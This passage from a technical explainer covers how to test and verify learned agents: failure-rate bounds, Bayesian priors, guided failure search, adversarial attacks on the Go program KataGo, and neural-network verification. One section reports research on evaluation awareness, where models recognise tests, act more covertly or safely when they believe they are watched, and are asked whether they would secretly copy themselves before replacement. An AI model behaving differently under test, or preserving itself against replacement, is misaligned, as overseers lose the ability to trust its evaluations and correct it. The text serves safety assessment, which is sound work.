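| Car | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1 | 3.7 | 13.7 | 14.5 |
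| Car | TRPO | 0.0 | 19.7 | 19.7 | 20.6 |
| Car | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Point | PPO | 0.0 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| Point | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8 | 2.0 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| Point | TRPO | 0.0 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 13.1 |
| Point | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

The test accepted only the TRPO-Lagrangian policies for the four-legged and point robots. A buyer who looked only at task completion would have been very happy with the ordinary TRPO policy for the four-legged robot, but that policy exceeded the safety budget in almost every episode.

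The TRPO-Lagrangian car failed because the bound on its failure rate was just above 5 per cent, although the observed rate was below it. At the same observed rate, about 16,000 episodes would have been enough to accept the car. A rejection can therefore mean either that a policy is bad or that the tester hasn't run enough trials.

GS and colleagues also added random errors to each policy's observations and actions. The errors were scaled to 0, 5 or 10 per cent of each quantity's full range, giving nine combinations. Because any of the nine resulting bounds could be wrong, they divided the permitted 10 per cent risk equally among the bounds, which is called the Bonferroni correction. The point robot's TRPO-Lagrangian policy still passed when only its actions were noisy, but it failed 68 per cent of the time with 10 per cent noise in both observations and actions. The PPO car had never failed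 its task in the undisturbed test, but 5 per cent noise in its observations alone made it fail 70 per cent of the time.

The researchers use "safe operational design domain" to mean the region of the grid where a policy passes, which is much narrower than the term's usual meaning. Random sensor errors can represent a dusty camera, but not an oil spill or a person lying on the floor. Whether a policy passes also depends on the safety budget. The test allowed a cost of 100 per episode, although the Lagrangian policies had trained with a limit of 25. GS and colleagues trained only one policy with each algorithm for each robot, so the table doesn't show which algorithm is safer in general.

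### Failures too rare to count

Ten thousand episodes can easily support a 5 per cent limit, but aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. By the 3/N rule, testers would need 3 billion hours without such a failure to support that limit, which would take one aircraft about 342,000 years of continuous flying, or a thousand aircraft about 342 years.

Butler and Finelli made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and considered two ways around it. The first is to project a falling failure rate into the future, but they found that this still takes far too much testing. The second is to run several separately written programs side by side and multiply their failure rates, so that three programs that each fail once in a thousand hours would all fail together once in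 a billion hours. This works only if the programs fail independently, and establishing that would take about as much data as testing the combined system directly.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (also 1993), Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. Suppose an assessor begins with no preference between possible failure rates λ and then sees t hours without a failure. The assessor's belief about λ becomes proportional to e^(−λt), and the probability of another t hours without a failure is

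∫ t · e^(−λt) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2

A system that has run without failure for ten years has, on this evidence alone, only a 50% chance of running without failure for another ten.

These arguments apply equally to a learned agent. Simulation makes trials easier to run, and importance sampling can reduce the number needed by drawing dangerous situations more often and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. But a simulator that is wrong about one situation in a million can't support a claim about a failure rate of one in a billion, however many episodes it runs.

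### Starting from earlier evidence

Littlewood and Strigini's even chance assumes that the assessor knows nothing before the test. In practice, engineers know how the system was designed and how similar systems have behaved. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) agree that road testing alone can't demonstrate very low accident rates, but argue that earlier analyses gave no credit for this kind of prior knowledge.

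It is hard to give credit without letting optimism decide the result. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify so much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains, the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as how confident they are that the failure rate meets an engineering goal. Infinitely many priors fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

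In an example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), this method needs 69 million fatality-free miles where Kalra and Paddock's needs 275 million. A short calculation shows how prior belief can produce such a saving. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident that a car's fatality rate is no higher than ε, one hundredth of the human rate p. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90 per cent exactly at ε and the other 10 per cent just above p. The odds that the car is safer than a human driver start at 9 to 1, and n clean miles multiply them by e^((p − ε)n). To reach 95 per cent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, the assessor needs

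n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) = 0.747 / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

The required mileage depends heavily on the assessor's starting confidence. At 80 per cent, the test takes 144 million miles. At 50 per cent it takes 273 million, so the prior saves almost no driving. At 95 per cent the assessor doesn't need to test the car at all. Most of the argument therefore depends on the evidence for the prior rather than on the road test.

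For a learned agent, that evidence might include proofs about the policy, an independent emergency brake, or interventions like those in the previous section. But it would be hard to justify 90 per cent confidence in a rate a hundred times better than a human driver's from any of these. The problem is harder still at 10⁻⁹ per hour, where a feasible test adds so little evidence that almost all the confidence has to come from the prior.

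Conservative Bayesian inference also requires much more testing once deaths occur. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* considers a claim that a car causes 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers. After 43 deaths in testing, conservative Bayesian inference needs ten to twenty times as many miles as the other methods to support this claim. This is reasonable for a safety argument, since the deaths give reason to doubt the beliefs that shortened the test.

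### Trials that are worth less than they seem

The calculations so far treat the trials as independent. Suppose the company runs its 45 spill episodes in three aisles, fifteen in each, and the robot's response depends entirely on the aisle. The test then contains only three independent results. If none of them is a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is 54 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, compared with 5 per cent for 45 independent trials without a failure.

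CORE-RL avoids this problem by resetting the simulator and drawing new starting conditions and noise for every episode. Physical tests can seldom do this completely, because many trials share the same floor, batteries and staff. For claims about new objects, Abuelsamen recommends counting the objects rather than the attempts. Twenty objects with five attempts each count as roughly twenty trials, not a hundred. Some Bayesian methods do not require independence, including several that *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites.

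The calculations also assume that the agent stays the same. If the hundred test cars received new software every month, each version would drive only about 1.8 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on its fatality rate would be around 150 times the human rate. The combined mileage of all the versions would be larger, but no single version would have driven that far.

Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at trends across updates. They fitted software reliability growth models to records of human drivers taking over from the car during 51 months of Waymo's public road tests. They found that the models could help plan further tests if someone keeps checking and correcting their predictions. This is a modest and sensible use of the records. The models predict takeovers, which depend partly on how cautious the human drivers are, and a falling trend doesn't bound the rate of fatal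 crashes in the latest version.

Choosing a robot by its test results causes a different problem. If the company trains 20 robots, each of which fails in exactly 5 per cent of spill episodes, and gives all of them the 45-episode test, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will pass without a failure. If the company installs that robot and reports only its record, the claimed 90 per cent confidence is invalid. The company can either give the chosen robot a fresh test or apply the Bonferroni correction, which would require 104 episodes without a failure from each of the 20. Gao and colleagues describe the same bias when developers repeatedly use the test to choose which saved version of a policy to keep.

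### When the test does not resemble the job

A bound on the failure probability applies only to the distribution that produced the trials. Abuelsamen cites a robot policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and in 47 of 50 real trials of the same task. Chance can't plausibly explain such a gap, and thousands of extra simulated trials would only have given a more precise estimate of the success rate in simulation, not in reality. This simulator underestimated the policy's success rate, but others may overestimate it, which is the more dangerous error.

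The gap can be even wider for language models. Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and have the model choose between prepared answers. In one test, the model plays a babysitter who can either keep a child safe or expose the child to something lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that drawing conclusions about safety from such answers requires two assumptions.

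Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call one of these assumptions scaffold-generalisation. It is the assumption that a bare language model's answers predict what it will do as an agent, when software called a scaffold supplies it with information and carries out its commands. They illustrate the difference with a model that is about to be replaced. In a questionnaire, the model is told this and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would have to notice it in an email, among messages about lunch and a document on fire safety, and would have many more actions available than answering yes or no. They acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and the question remains open.

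Tests of complete agents are also affected by the other assumption, situation-generalisation, which is that behaviour in the tested situations is a good guide to behaviour in the rest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that a few tests can show that a car is safe to drive, because it will behave similarly in many other situations. A few tests can't give the same assurance about agents with complex behaviour, and a few severe failures can outweigh many good responses. They conclude that current evidence doesn't support general claims about an agent's safety.

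The binomial bound holds even if the agent's behaviour in one situation reveals nothing about its behaviour in another, as long as the tester draws situations at random from those the agent will meet. A warehouse company can approximate this by sampling from its own logs of orders and incidents. The developer of a general-purpose agent can't list the jobs that customers will give it next year, so a set of test questions isn't a random sample of those jobs. A company that uses the agent for one narrow job can come much closer to a random sample, provided that the job doesn't change.

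An agent may also behave differently because something in the situation indicates a test. Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell tests from real use. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier study of 1,000 transcripts in which models scored up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. *EvalDetectBench* also finds that scores depend on which model generated the transcripts, so some of the apparent recognition may come from differences in style.

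How often a model spontaneously mentions being tested is a poor guide to its ability to recognise tests. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5 per cent of the time. Yet the share of interactions in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. A tester who only searched the transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Both models now have successors, so the exact rates are out of date.

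The difference between test prompts and real ones also shows up in models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading this activity could separate the two with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models examined. This doesn't show that the models act on the difference. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes better evidence, an intervention by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions.

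Signs of a test are thus another possible coincidental cue, since they accompany good behaviour in every trial and are absent in real use. Suppose an agent recognises 90 per cent of tests and never fails in those, but fails in 10 per cent of all other episodes. It therefore fails in 1 per cent of tests. After 10,000 trials with 100 failures, the 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.2 per cent, while the failure rate in real use is 10 per cent.

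More trials of the same kind can't reveal whether an agent behaves better when it recognises a test. The tester can build trials from records of real work, so that they contain fewer signs of testing, and measure how often the agent still recognises them as tests. The tester can also add an obvious sign of testing to a random half of the trials and compare the failure rates. If the agent fails less often when the sign is present, its test record will overstate its safety at work.

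## Searching for failures

Random trials mostly test situations that a good agent handles easily, so even thousands of them can miss a rare failure. The warehouse company could learn more from the same number of trials by choosing situations that are likely to cause trouble, such as oil on a ramp or a worker kneeling behind a rack.

Testers look for failures with two aims. In failure search, they want to find at least one situation in which the agent fails, so that developers can study the fault and repair it. In risk estimation, they want to know how often the agent will fail in ordinary use, which is harder. If a robot crashes in 5 of 20 situations that a tester chose for their difficulty, it clearly needs repair, but that doesn't mean it will crash in 25 per cent of ordinary situations.

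### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) tested agents on two simulated tasks. Some agents had to keep a humanoid standing from a random starting pose, and others had to drive a car round a random track without hitting a wall. The median humanoid agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes.

The method relies on a failure predictor f(x), which estimates the chance that the agent fails from a starting situation x. The predictor needs many examples of failure, but the finished agent rarely fails. Even 300,000 more episodes, about as many as its whole training took, would yield only about three falls. The researchers therefore used records from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and fell far more often. They trained the predictor on each episode's starting pose, stage of training and outcome.

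A predictor trained on weaker agents will usually overstate the risk, but this does little harm. Suppose an early version falls a thousand times as often as the finished agent from every pose. The predictor's estimates will be much too high, but it will still rank the poses correctly, and the tester only needs the ranking. The method doesn't work if the finished agent fails in ways that the weaker versions never did.

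To find a failure, the tester draws a batch of ordinary starting poses, runs the predictor on all of them and tests the agent only from the pose with the highest predicted risk. The tester repeats this with new batches until the agent fails. Running the predictor takes almost no time compared with running the agent. For the median humanoid agent, the search took 33 episodes instead of 110,000, which cut the expected time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. For the median driving agent, it took 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

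A simpler approach is to rerun the starting poses that caused falls during training. This needed about 10,000 episodes to find a fall for the median humanoid agent. For one agent it found none, even though that agent still fell from other poses.

### From found failures to a failure rate

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate how often an agent fails. They did this by importance sampling, weighting each result to correct for the extra tests in dangerous situations. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary use and Q(x) its probability in the test. If Cₜ is 1 when test t ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n tests is

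p̂ = (1/n) Σ Wₜ · Cₜ, where Wₜ = P(xₜ) / Q(xₜ)

A situation that is ten times as common in the test as in ordinary use gets a weight of one tenth. The estimate is right on average for any choice of Q that gives some chance to every situation in which the agent can fail. However, some choices give much steadier estimates than others. The steadiest is

Q(x) ∝ √f(x) · P(x)

if f gives the true chance of failure. The tester can produce this distribution by drawing ordinary situations and keeping each one with probability √f(x).

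Suppose 1 per cent of the warehouse robot's episodes involve an oily aisle, where it fails 4 per cent of the time, and the rest involve dry aisles, where it fails four times in a million. Its true failure probability is 0.01 × 0.04 + 0.99 × 0.000004, or about 0.000404. √f · P is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 for oily aisles and 0.002 × 0.99 = 0.00198 for dry ones, so the formula divides the tests almost equally between them. The table shows the expected results of 1,000 tests.

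| | Oily aisles | Dry aisles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary episodes | 1% | 99% |
| Number of tests | 500 | 500 |
| Weight of each failure | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Expected failures | 20 | 0.002 |

Twenty failures in oily aisles give an estimate of 20 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.0004, which is very close to the true failure rate. A thousand random trials would produce no failures about two thirds of the time, and seeing twenty would take about 50,000 trials.

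In the humanoid experiment, guided testing needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three with 95 per cent confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. This 34-fold reduction is smaller than the reduction of more than 3,000-fold for finding a single failure, because an estimate must cover every common kind of failure, not only the easiest one to find.

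The researchers then compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. Random testing found no failure in 36 of them, so it could not show which of the 36 was safest. Guided testing soon exposed the weaker ones, and the version chosen with it was at least three times as reliable as the one chosen with random testing.

The main danger is a predictor that misses a kind of failure. Suppose the robot also hits people who kneel in dry aisles, which raises its failure rate there to one in a thousand, but the predictor still rates dry aisles as safe. The true failure probability is now about 0.0014. About 61 per cent of the time, none of the 500 dry tests will reveal the problem, and the estimate will stay near 0.0004. If one test reveals it, that single failure adds about five times as much to the estimate as the twenty failures in oily aisles together. The method is still right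 on average, but most companies that used it once would get an estimate that was far too low.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones. If the random tests find several failures, the tester uses the estimate from those tests instead. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it helps only with failures common enough for random tests to find.

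### Testing near the boundary

Testers can also find difficult situations by solving the task independently and recording where the attempt nearly failed. Tappler and colleagues (2022) did this for the video game Super Mario Bros. in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*. Their program tries one action after another until the character dies or reaches the end of the level. After a death, it backtracks to the last point with an untried action and continues from there.

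In the paper, a state is bad if every policy is certain to fail from it. A boundary state is not bad, but at least one action there can lead to a bad state. In one example, the program runs into a dead end after state 1 and another after state 7 before it reaches the goal in state 10. States 1 and 7 are therefore boundary states.

When an action can have several results, the program has to try it repeatedly to find them all. It needs 22 tries for a 90 per cent chance of finding a result that occurs one time in ten, by the same calculation as for a record without failures.

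To test a trained agent, the tester replays the program's actions up to a boundary state and then lets the agent play for 40 steps. An agent that could only run and jump to the right died in about 10 per cent of these tests, and one with the largest set of moves died in about 38 per cent. Starting a few steps before or after each boundary state exposed further failures. The program had already found a way from each of these states to the end of the level, so the agents could in principle have survived. AIProbe's planner likewise checks that a task is possible.

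These percentages aren't failure probabilities for the game, because all the tests lie along one route and an agent might never get into such positions by itself. A robot that always keeps well away from the edge of a loading bay could do badly in tests that start at the edge and still be safe at work.

Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, looks for the boundary in a task's conditions instead. Kim first ran 20,000 simulated trials in which a robot arm had to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, half with a Franka Panda arm and half with a UR5e. These trials were spread evenly over factors such as the object's mass. The Franka failed in 66.7 per cent of its trials and the UR5e, which had a suction gripper and faced fewer varying factors, in 25.7 per cent. For each continuous factor, Kim then found the range in which the Franka succeeded between 30 and 70 per cent of the time. Kim concentrated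 another 10,000 trials on these ranges, and the Franka failed in 36.1 per cent of these trials.

The arm had not improved between the stages. Kim used the same controller throughout and changed only the mix of conditions, so neither rate predicts how often the arm would fail in a factory. The trials are more useful as a map. Kim fitted a formula for the friction at which the Franka has an even chance of success with an object of m kilograms:

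μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

An object of 0.1 kilograms needs a friction coefficient of about 0.43. For a one-kilogram object, the formula gives 0.82 but the figure in the paper's text is 0.62, so users should check the boundary before relying on it. The AUROC of a model that predicts failure from all the factors rose slightly with the second stage, from 0.754 to 0.780, but the model also had twice as much data.

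These 30,000 trials used a hand-written controller, so they demonstrate a sampling method but provide no evidence about learned agents. They do show that a fixed list of tests can miss failures. With a Franka arm, the scripted controller passed all 68 of Kim's standard scenarios but failed two thirds of the evenly spread trials.

### Genetic search

A tester can also build new failures from old episodes. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif et al., 2022) presents STARLA, a tool that does this with a genetic algorithm. STARLA starts with 1,500 random episodes and scores an episode as more promising if the agent earned little reward, if a separate model predicts a failure, or if the agent was uncertain, meaning that it rated its second-choice action almost as highly as its first.

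STARLA creates new episodes from the promising ones in two ways. It can cut two episodes at points where the agent expects nearly the same future reward for each action in both, and swap their endings. It can also change one state slightly, for instance by tilting a pole, and let the agent continue from there. It carries the best results into the next round, for up to ten rounds.

One test used Cart-Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and fails if the cart leaves the track. With the same budget of 5,441 episodes, STARLA found an average of 2,367 failing episodes and random testing found 1,789. In a second task, Mountain Car, STARLA found 466 and random testing found 390, with a budget of 2,948. These gains are modest, and failures were easy to find in these agents, since the Cart-Pole agent failed in about a third of random test episodes. The experiment provides little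 evidence about how STARLA would perform on an agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes.

A large collection of failures can still help developers see what they have in common. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees to separate failing episodes from successful ones. One of the rules describes a cart close to the right-hand end of the track with the pole leaning strongly to the right. The agent can save the pole only by pushing right, which takes the cart off the track. A developer who knows this can train the agent to correct the pole earlier. For the warehouse robot, a similar rule might link most failures to oil without a yellow sign. The company could then check that link with an intervention.

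### Tests that many policies fail

A search aimed at one trained copy may find faults that only this copy has. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* therefore selects tests with a group of policies. With m policies and O(x, π) equal to 1 when policy π fails test x, the difficulty of the test is

(1/m) Σ O(x, πⱼ), if at least one policy passes, and 0 otherwise

A test gets the highest possible score if 14 of 15 policies fail it, but zero if all 15 fail, because it may be impossible to pass. To keep the tests varied, the method sorts them by how confident the policies were and how differently they behaved, then keeps only the hardest test in each category.

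The researchers trained more than 100 policies on each of four simple video games and used an existing tool to find situations in which the best policy failed. They kept the situations that another policy could handle and tested 20 other strong policies on them. These policies failed 23.5 per cent of the time in Breakout and 87.7 per cent in Space Invaders. Most faults in Breakout were therefore partly due to luck in training, while most in Space Invaders were common to policies trained the same way. A developer can use this difference to decide whether to try another trained policy or change the training. Using 15 policies instead of one to select the tests raised the failure rates by 5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the game.

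In Space Invaders, only 38.3 per cent of the situations that the tool generated could be passed by at least one policy. The researchers suspect that many of the others were impossible. But the scoring rule can't separate impossible tests from those that every policy fails because of a shared fault. If all 15 policies rely on the same coincidental cue, they may all fail a test where it is missing, and the method will discard that test. An independent planner could allow such tests to be kept by showing that they have a solution.

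### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides strong evidence that a highly skilled agent can still have serious faults. KataGo, a program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attacking programs that could beat it, with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

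The attackers were programs trained by playing against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. They could query its network to see which moves it was likely to make, but could not inspect its weights. The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games, but only when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. The researchers blocked this attack with a fixed rule and trained another attacker, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and leave it unprotected until it was too late. This attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

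The attackers lose to amateurs and beat KataGo only by steering the game into positions it misjudges. Human experts have learned the ring attack and used it to beat several Go programs, so the fault is not limited to one trained program.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already added positions from the ring attack to a small share of the program's training games. For the second, the researchers trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they built a new program with a different type of network, a vision transformer. They then trained new attackers against each of the three programs. The table gives the attackers' win rates and the number of positions the defending program examined per move.

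| Defending program | New attack | Positions examined | Attacker won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of defence | Ring, final attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42 |
| Nine rounds of defence | Ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds of defence | Ring, attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4 |
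| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78 |

The defences did help. The separately trained attacker almost stopped winning when the program looked further ahead. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27 per cent of games when the program examined 65,536 positions. But none of the defended programs was secure, and most of the attacks were variations on a trick that an amateur can learn to avoid. The newest KataGo network tested dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to later versions.

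The vision transformer's losses are evidence against the theory that KataGo's type of network causes the fault. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays against itself faces an opponent that makes the same errors, so it may never reach the positions that would correct them. A warehouse robot trained only alongside copies of itself could have a similar problem when it has to work around people.

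These win rates overstate how often the agent would fail in normal use, because ordinary opponents seldom build such positions. They matter most where somebody could gain by provoking a failure, as a driver could by learning how to make driverless cars give way. For accidents, they show only that a record of excellent average performance doesn't rule out a systematic fault in situations the record hardly covers.

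### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret than a series of random trials without failures. The bound of about 3/N on the failure probability doesn't apply, because the tester didn't draw the situations from ordinary use. The result could mean that the agent is safe or that the search was poor.

The Go experiments show how a poor search can make a defence appear to work. In three of the nine rounds, the new attacker did relatively badly against the program it had trained to beat. But the attacker from the final round could beat all the earlier programs, including those three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three programs had been no more robust than the final one and that the attackers trained against them had got stuck during training.

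The failure of an old attack after a repair is also weak evidence that the repair worked. KataGo's extra training cut the original ring attacker's win rate to zero. Further training against the repaired program brought the attacker's win rate back up to 92 per cent, and took 8 per cent as much computation as the defensive training. A company that has fixed its robot's response to one oil spill should therefore repeat the old tests and also run a new search for failures in the repaired robot.

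Planted faults can test both a search and an oracle. The company could modify copies of its robot so that one ignores kneeling people and another brakes late on ramps, then count how many of these faults the search detects. If the search misses half of them, a search of the real robot that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the robot has no faults. Even a search that detects every planted fault may miss other kinds of fault.

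As a stricter check, Uesato and colleagues ran 20 million random episodes with the humanoid and confirmed that the guided estimates agreed with the results. This is good evidence that the predictor had not overlooked a common kind of failure. But a company that could run that many random trials would have little need for the guided method.

### Whether the failures could really happen

A search can also find failures that would never occur in practice. This risk depends on how the method produces its situations. The humanoid search tests only starting poses from the ordinary distribution, so every failure it finds could occur under that distribution. In Super Mario Bros., legal moves can reach the boundary states, but the agent itself might never reach them. STARLA's spliced episodes may be impossible, because two states with the same expected rewards can differ physically.

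Zolfagharian and colleagues therefore rerun the final episodes. If the agent departs from the planned actions, they replace what it observes with the state recorded in the episode, and discard the episode if the agent still chooses a different action. They justify the replacement by noting that the observed and recorded states are usually very similar and that real sensors are imperfect. As a result, some of the reported failures depend on the agent receiving slightly false information.

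A failure found in an unrealistic situation may still point to a real weakness, so a developer shouldn't simply ignore it. But fixing it takes time and may make the agent worse at its ordinary work. A sensible first step is to look for the most realistic situation that still produces the same failure.

Errors in the simulator can cause a search to report false failures or miss real ones. For example, if the simulated floor is more slippery than the real one, the search may report crashes that the real robot would avoid. Replaying those crashes carefully on the real robot will expose the mistake. If the simulated floor has too much grip, the search will miss real crashes, and replaying its results won't reveal them.

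Importance sampling doesn't correct such errors. In the warehouse example, almost all of the estimate comes from the oily aisles. If the robot really fails there 8 per cent of the time instead of 4, the true failure probability is about twice the estimate. The same happens if oil is twice as common as the company assumed, because the weights depend on P(x). Guided testing may even increase the error, because it concentrates on spills and collisions, which are often the hardest things to simulate accurately.

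Kim reports that a version of GR00T N1.6, a robot model from NVIDIA, succeeded in 97.65 per cent of trials in the simulator it had been fine-tuned for, but failed all 68 scenarios in Kim's simulator, including those with ordinary objects and lighting. Six other learned models also scored zero in Kim's simulator. Kim attributes the gap to differences in images, physics and objects, and cites a scripted controller that passed every scenario as evidence that the test software worked. But a script presumably doesn't need the camera images, or the step that converts a model's output into arm movements, so a fault in either could also explain the zeros. The result is good evidence that a high score in one simulator may not carry over to another, but much weaker evidence about how these models would perform on a real factory floor, which only trials with real robots can settle.

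## Proving properties of a trained policy

Testing always leaves some situations untried. Formal verification can cover every situation in a stated region because it involves proving properties from the policy's arithmetic instead of running the policy on examples. If the warehouse company proves that its robot never drives forward when its sensors show an obstacle directly ahead, the result holds for every sensor reading in the stated region, including those no tester tried.

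Like a test record, the proof applies only to one trained copy, so the company has to repeat it whenever it retrains the robot.

### One decision at a time

The simplest kind of proof concerns a single decision. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define the problem by a policy f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The policy violates the property if

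f(x) ∈ Y for some x ∈ X

In one example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. It measures distances with lidar, a laser rangefinder, then scores driving forward, turning left and turning right, and takes the action with the highest score. The set X contains the expected readings for this situation and every reading within the sensor's error of them. The set Y contains every combination of scores that would make the robot drive forward. The verifier tries either to prove that no reading in X produces scores in Y or to find a counterexample, a reading that the company can then replay.

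### Bounds on a two-neuron network

A very small network is enough to show how such a proof works. Let its only input x be the sideways position of the obstacle, from −1 at the left edge of the robot's path to 1 at the right edge. Two neurons compute

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x)

The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network's output is the score for driving forward minus the better of the two scores for turning:

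s = h₁ + h₂ − 1.5

The robot drives forward if s is zero or more, so the company wants to prove that s is negative for every x from −1 to 1.

Interval bound propagation carries the range of the input through the network one step at a time. Over the whole range of x, each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so s lies between −1.5 and 0.5. That range includes positive numbers, so it doesn't show whether s can actually be positive. The bound is correct but loose, because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which would require the obstacle to be at both edges of the path at once.

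Splitting the range at zero solves the problem:

| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1.5 to 0.5 | Undecided |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | Proved |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | −1.5 to −0.5 | Proved |

If the last number in the formula were 0.8 instead of 1.5, the property would be false, so no amount of splitting would prove it. But splitting would reveal where it fails. For x between 0.9 and 1, s would lie between 0.1 and 0.2, so every input in that piece would be a counterexample.

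Splitting takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Halving the range of each of 20 lidar readings gives more than a million (2²⁰) pieces. Modern verifiers therefore use tighter bounds, written as linear functions of the input. In the example, h₁ is never more than 0.5 + 0.5x and h₂ is never more than 0.5 − 0.5x. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels, which leaves s ≤ −0.5 without any splitting. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses such bounds and splits the problem only where they are too loose.

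### Exact solvers and ACAS Xu

An exact solver reaches a definite answer if it has enough time. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning zero. Once the solver has fixed which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, and standard linear programming can find its largest output. The two-neuron network has four combinations of on and off. The neurons can't both be on with positive values, and the other cases give a maximum of exactly −0.5.

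The number of on/off combinations doubles with each ReLU neuron, so 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a solver that avoids trying most of them. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver temporarily allows input and output values that don't satisfy the ReLU function, corrects them as it goes, and considers the on and off cases separately only when corrections are not enough. This let it handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

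No such shortcut is likely to work on every network. Marzari and colleagues cite the same 2017 work for the result that the problem is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on a large class of difficult problems, including Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tests whose designer turned 100 such formulas, with up to 100 variables each, into ReLU networks that produce a certain output only if the formula can be true. Four verifiers solved all 100, so a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable in many cases.

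The standard test case comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs describing the two aircraft, and five outputs, one per advisory. Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. They check four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 checks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 within 116 seconds per check. The property held in 139 cases and had a counterexample in 47.

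Even the 139 proofs don't establish that two aircraft will never collide. Each proof covers a single advisory, and an unsafe advisory can follow a safe one a few seconds later.

### How large a network can be

The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table shows how many checks α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, resolved for some of these networks. Time limits differed between tasks.

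| Network | Parameters | Checks | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
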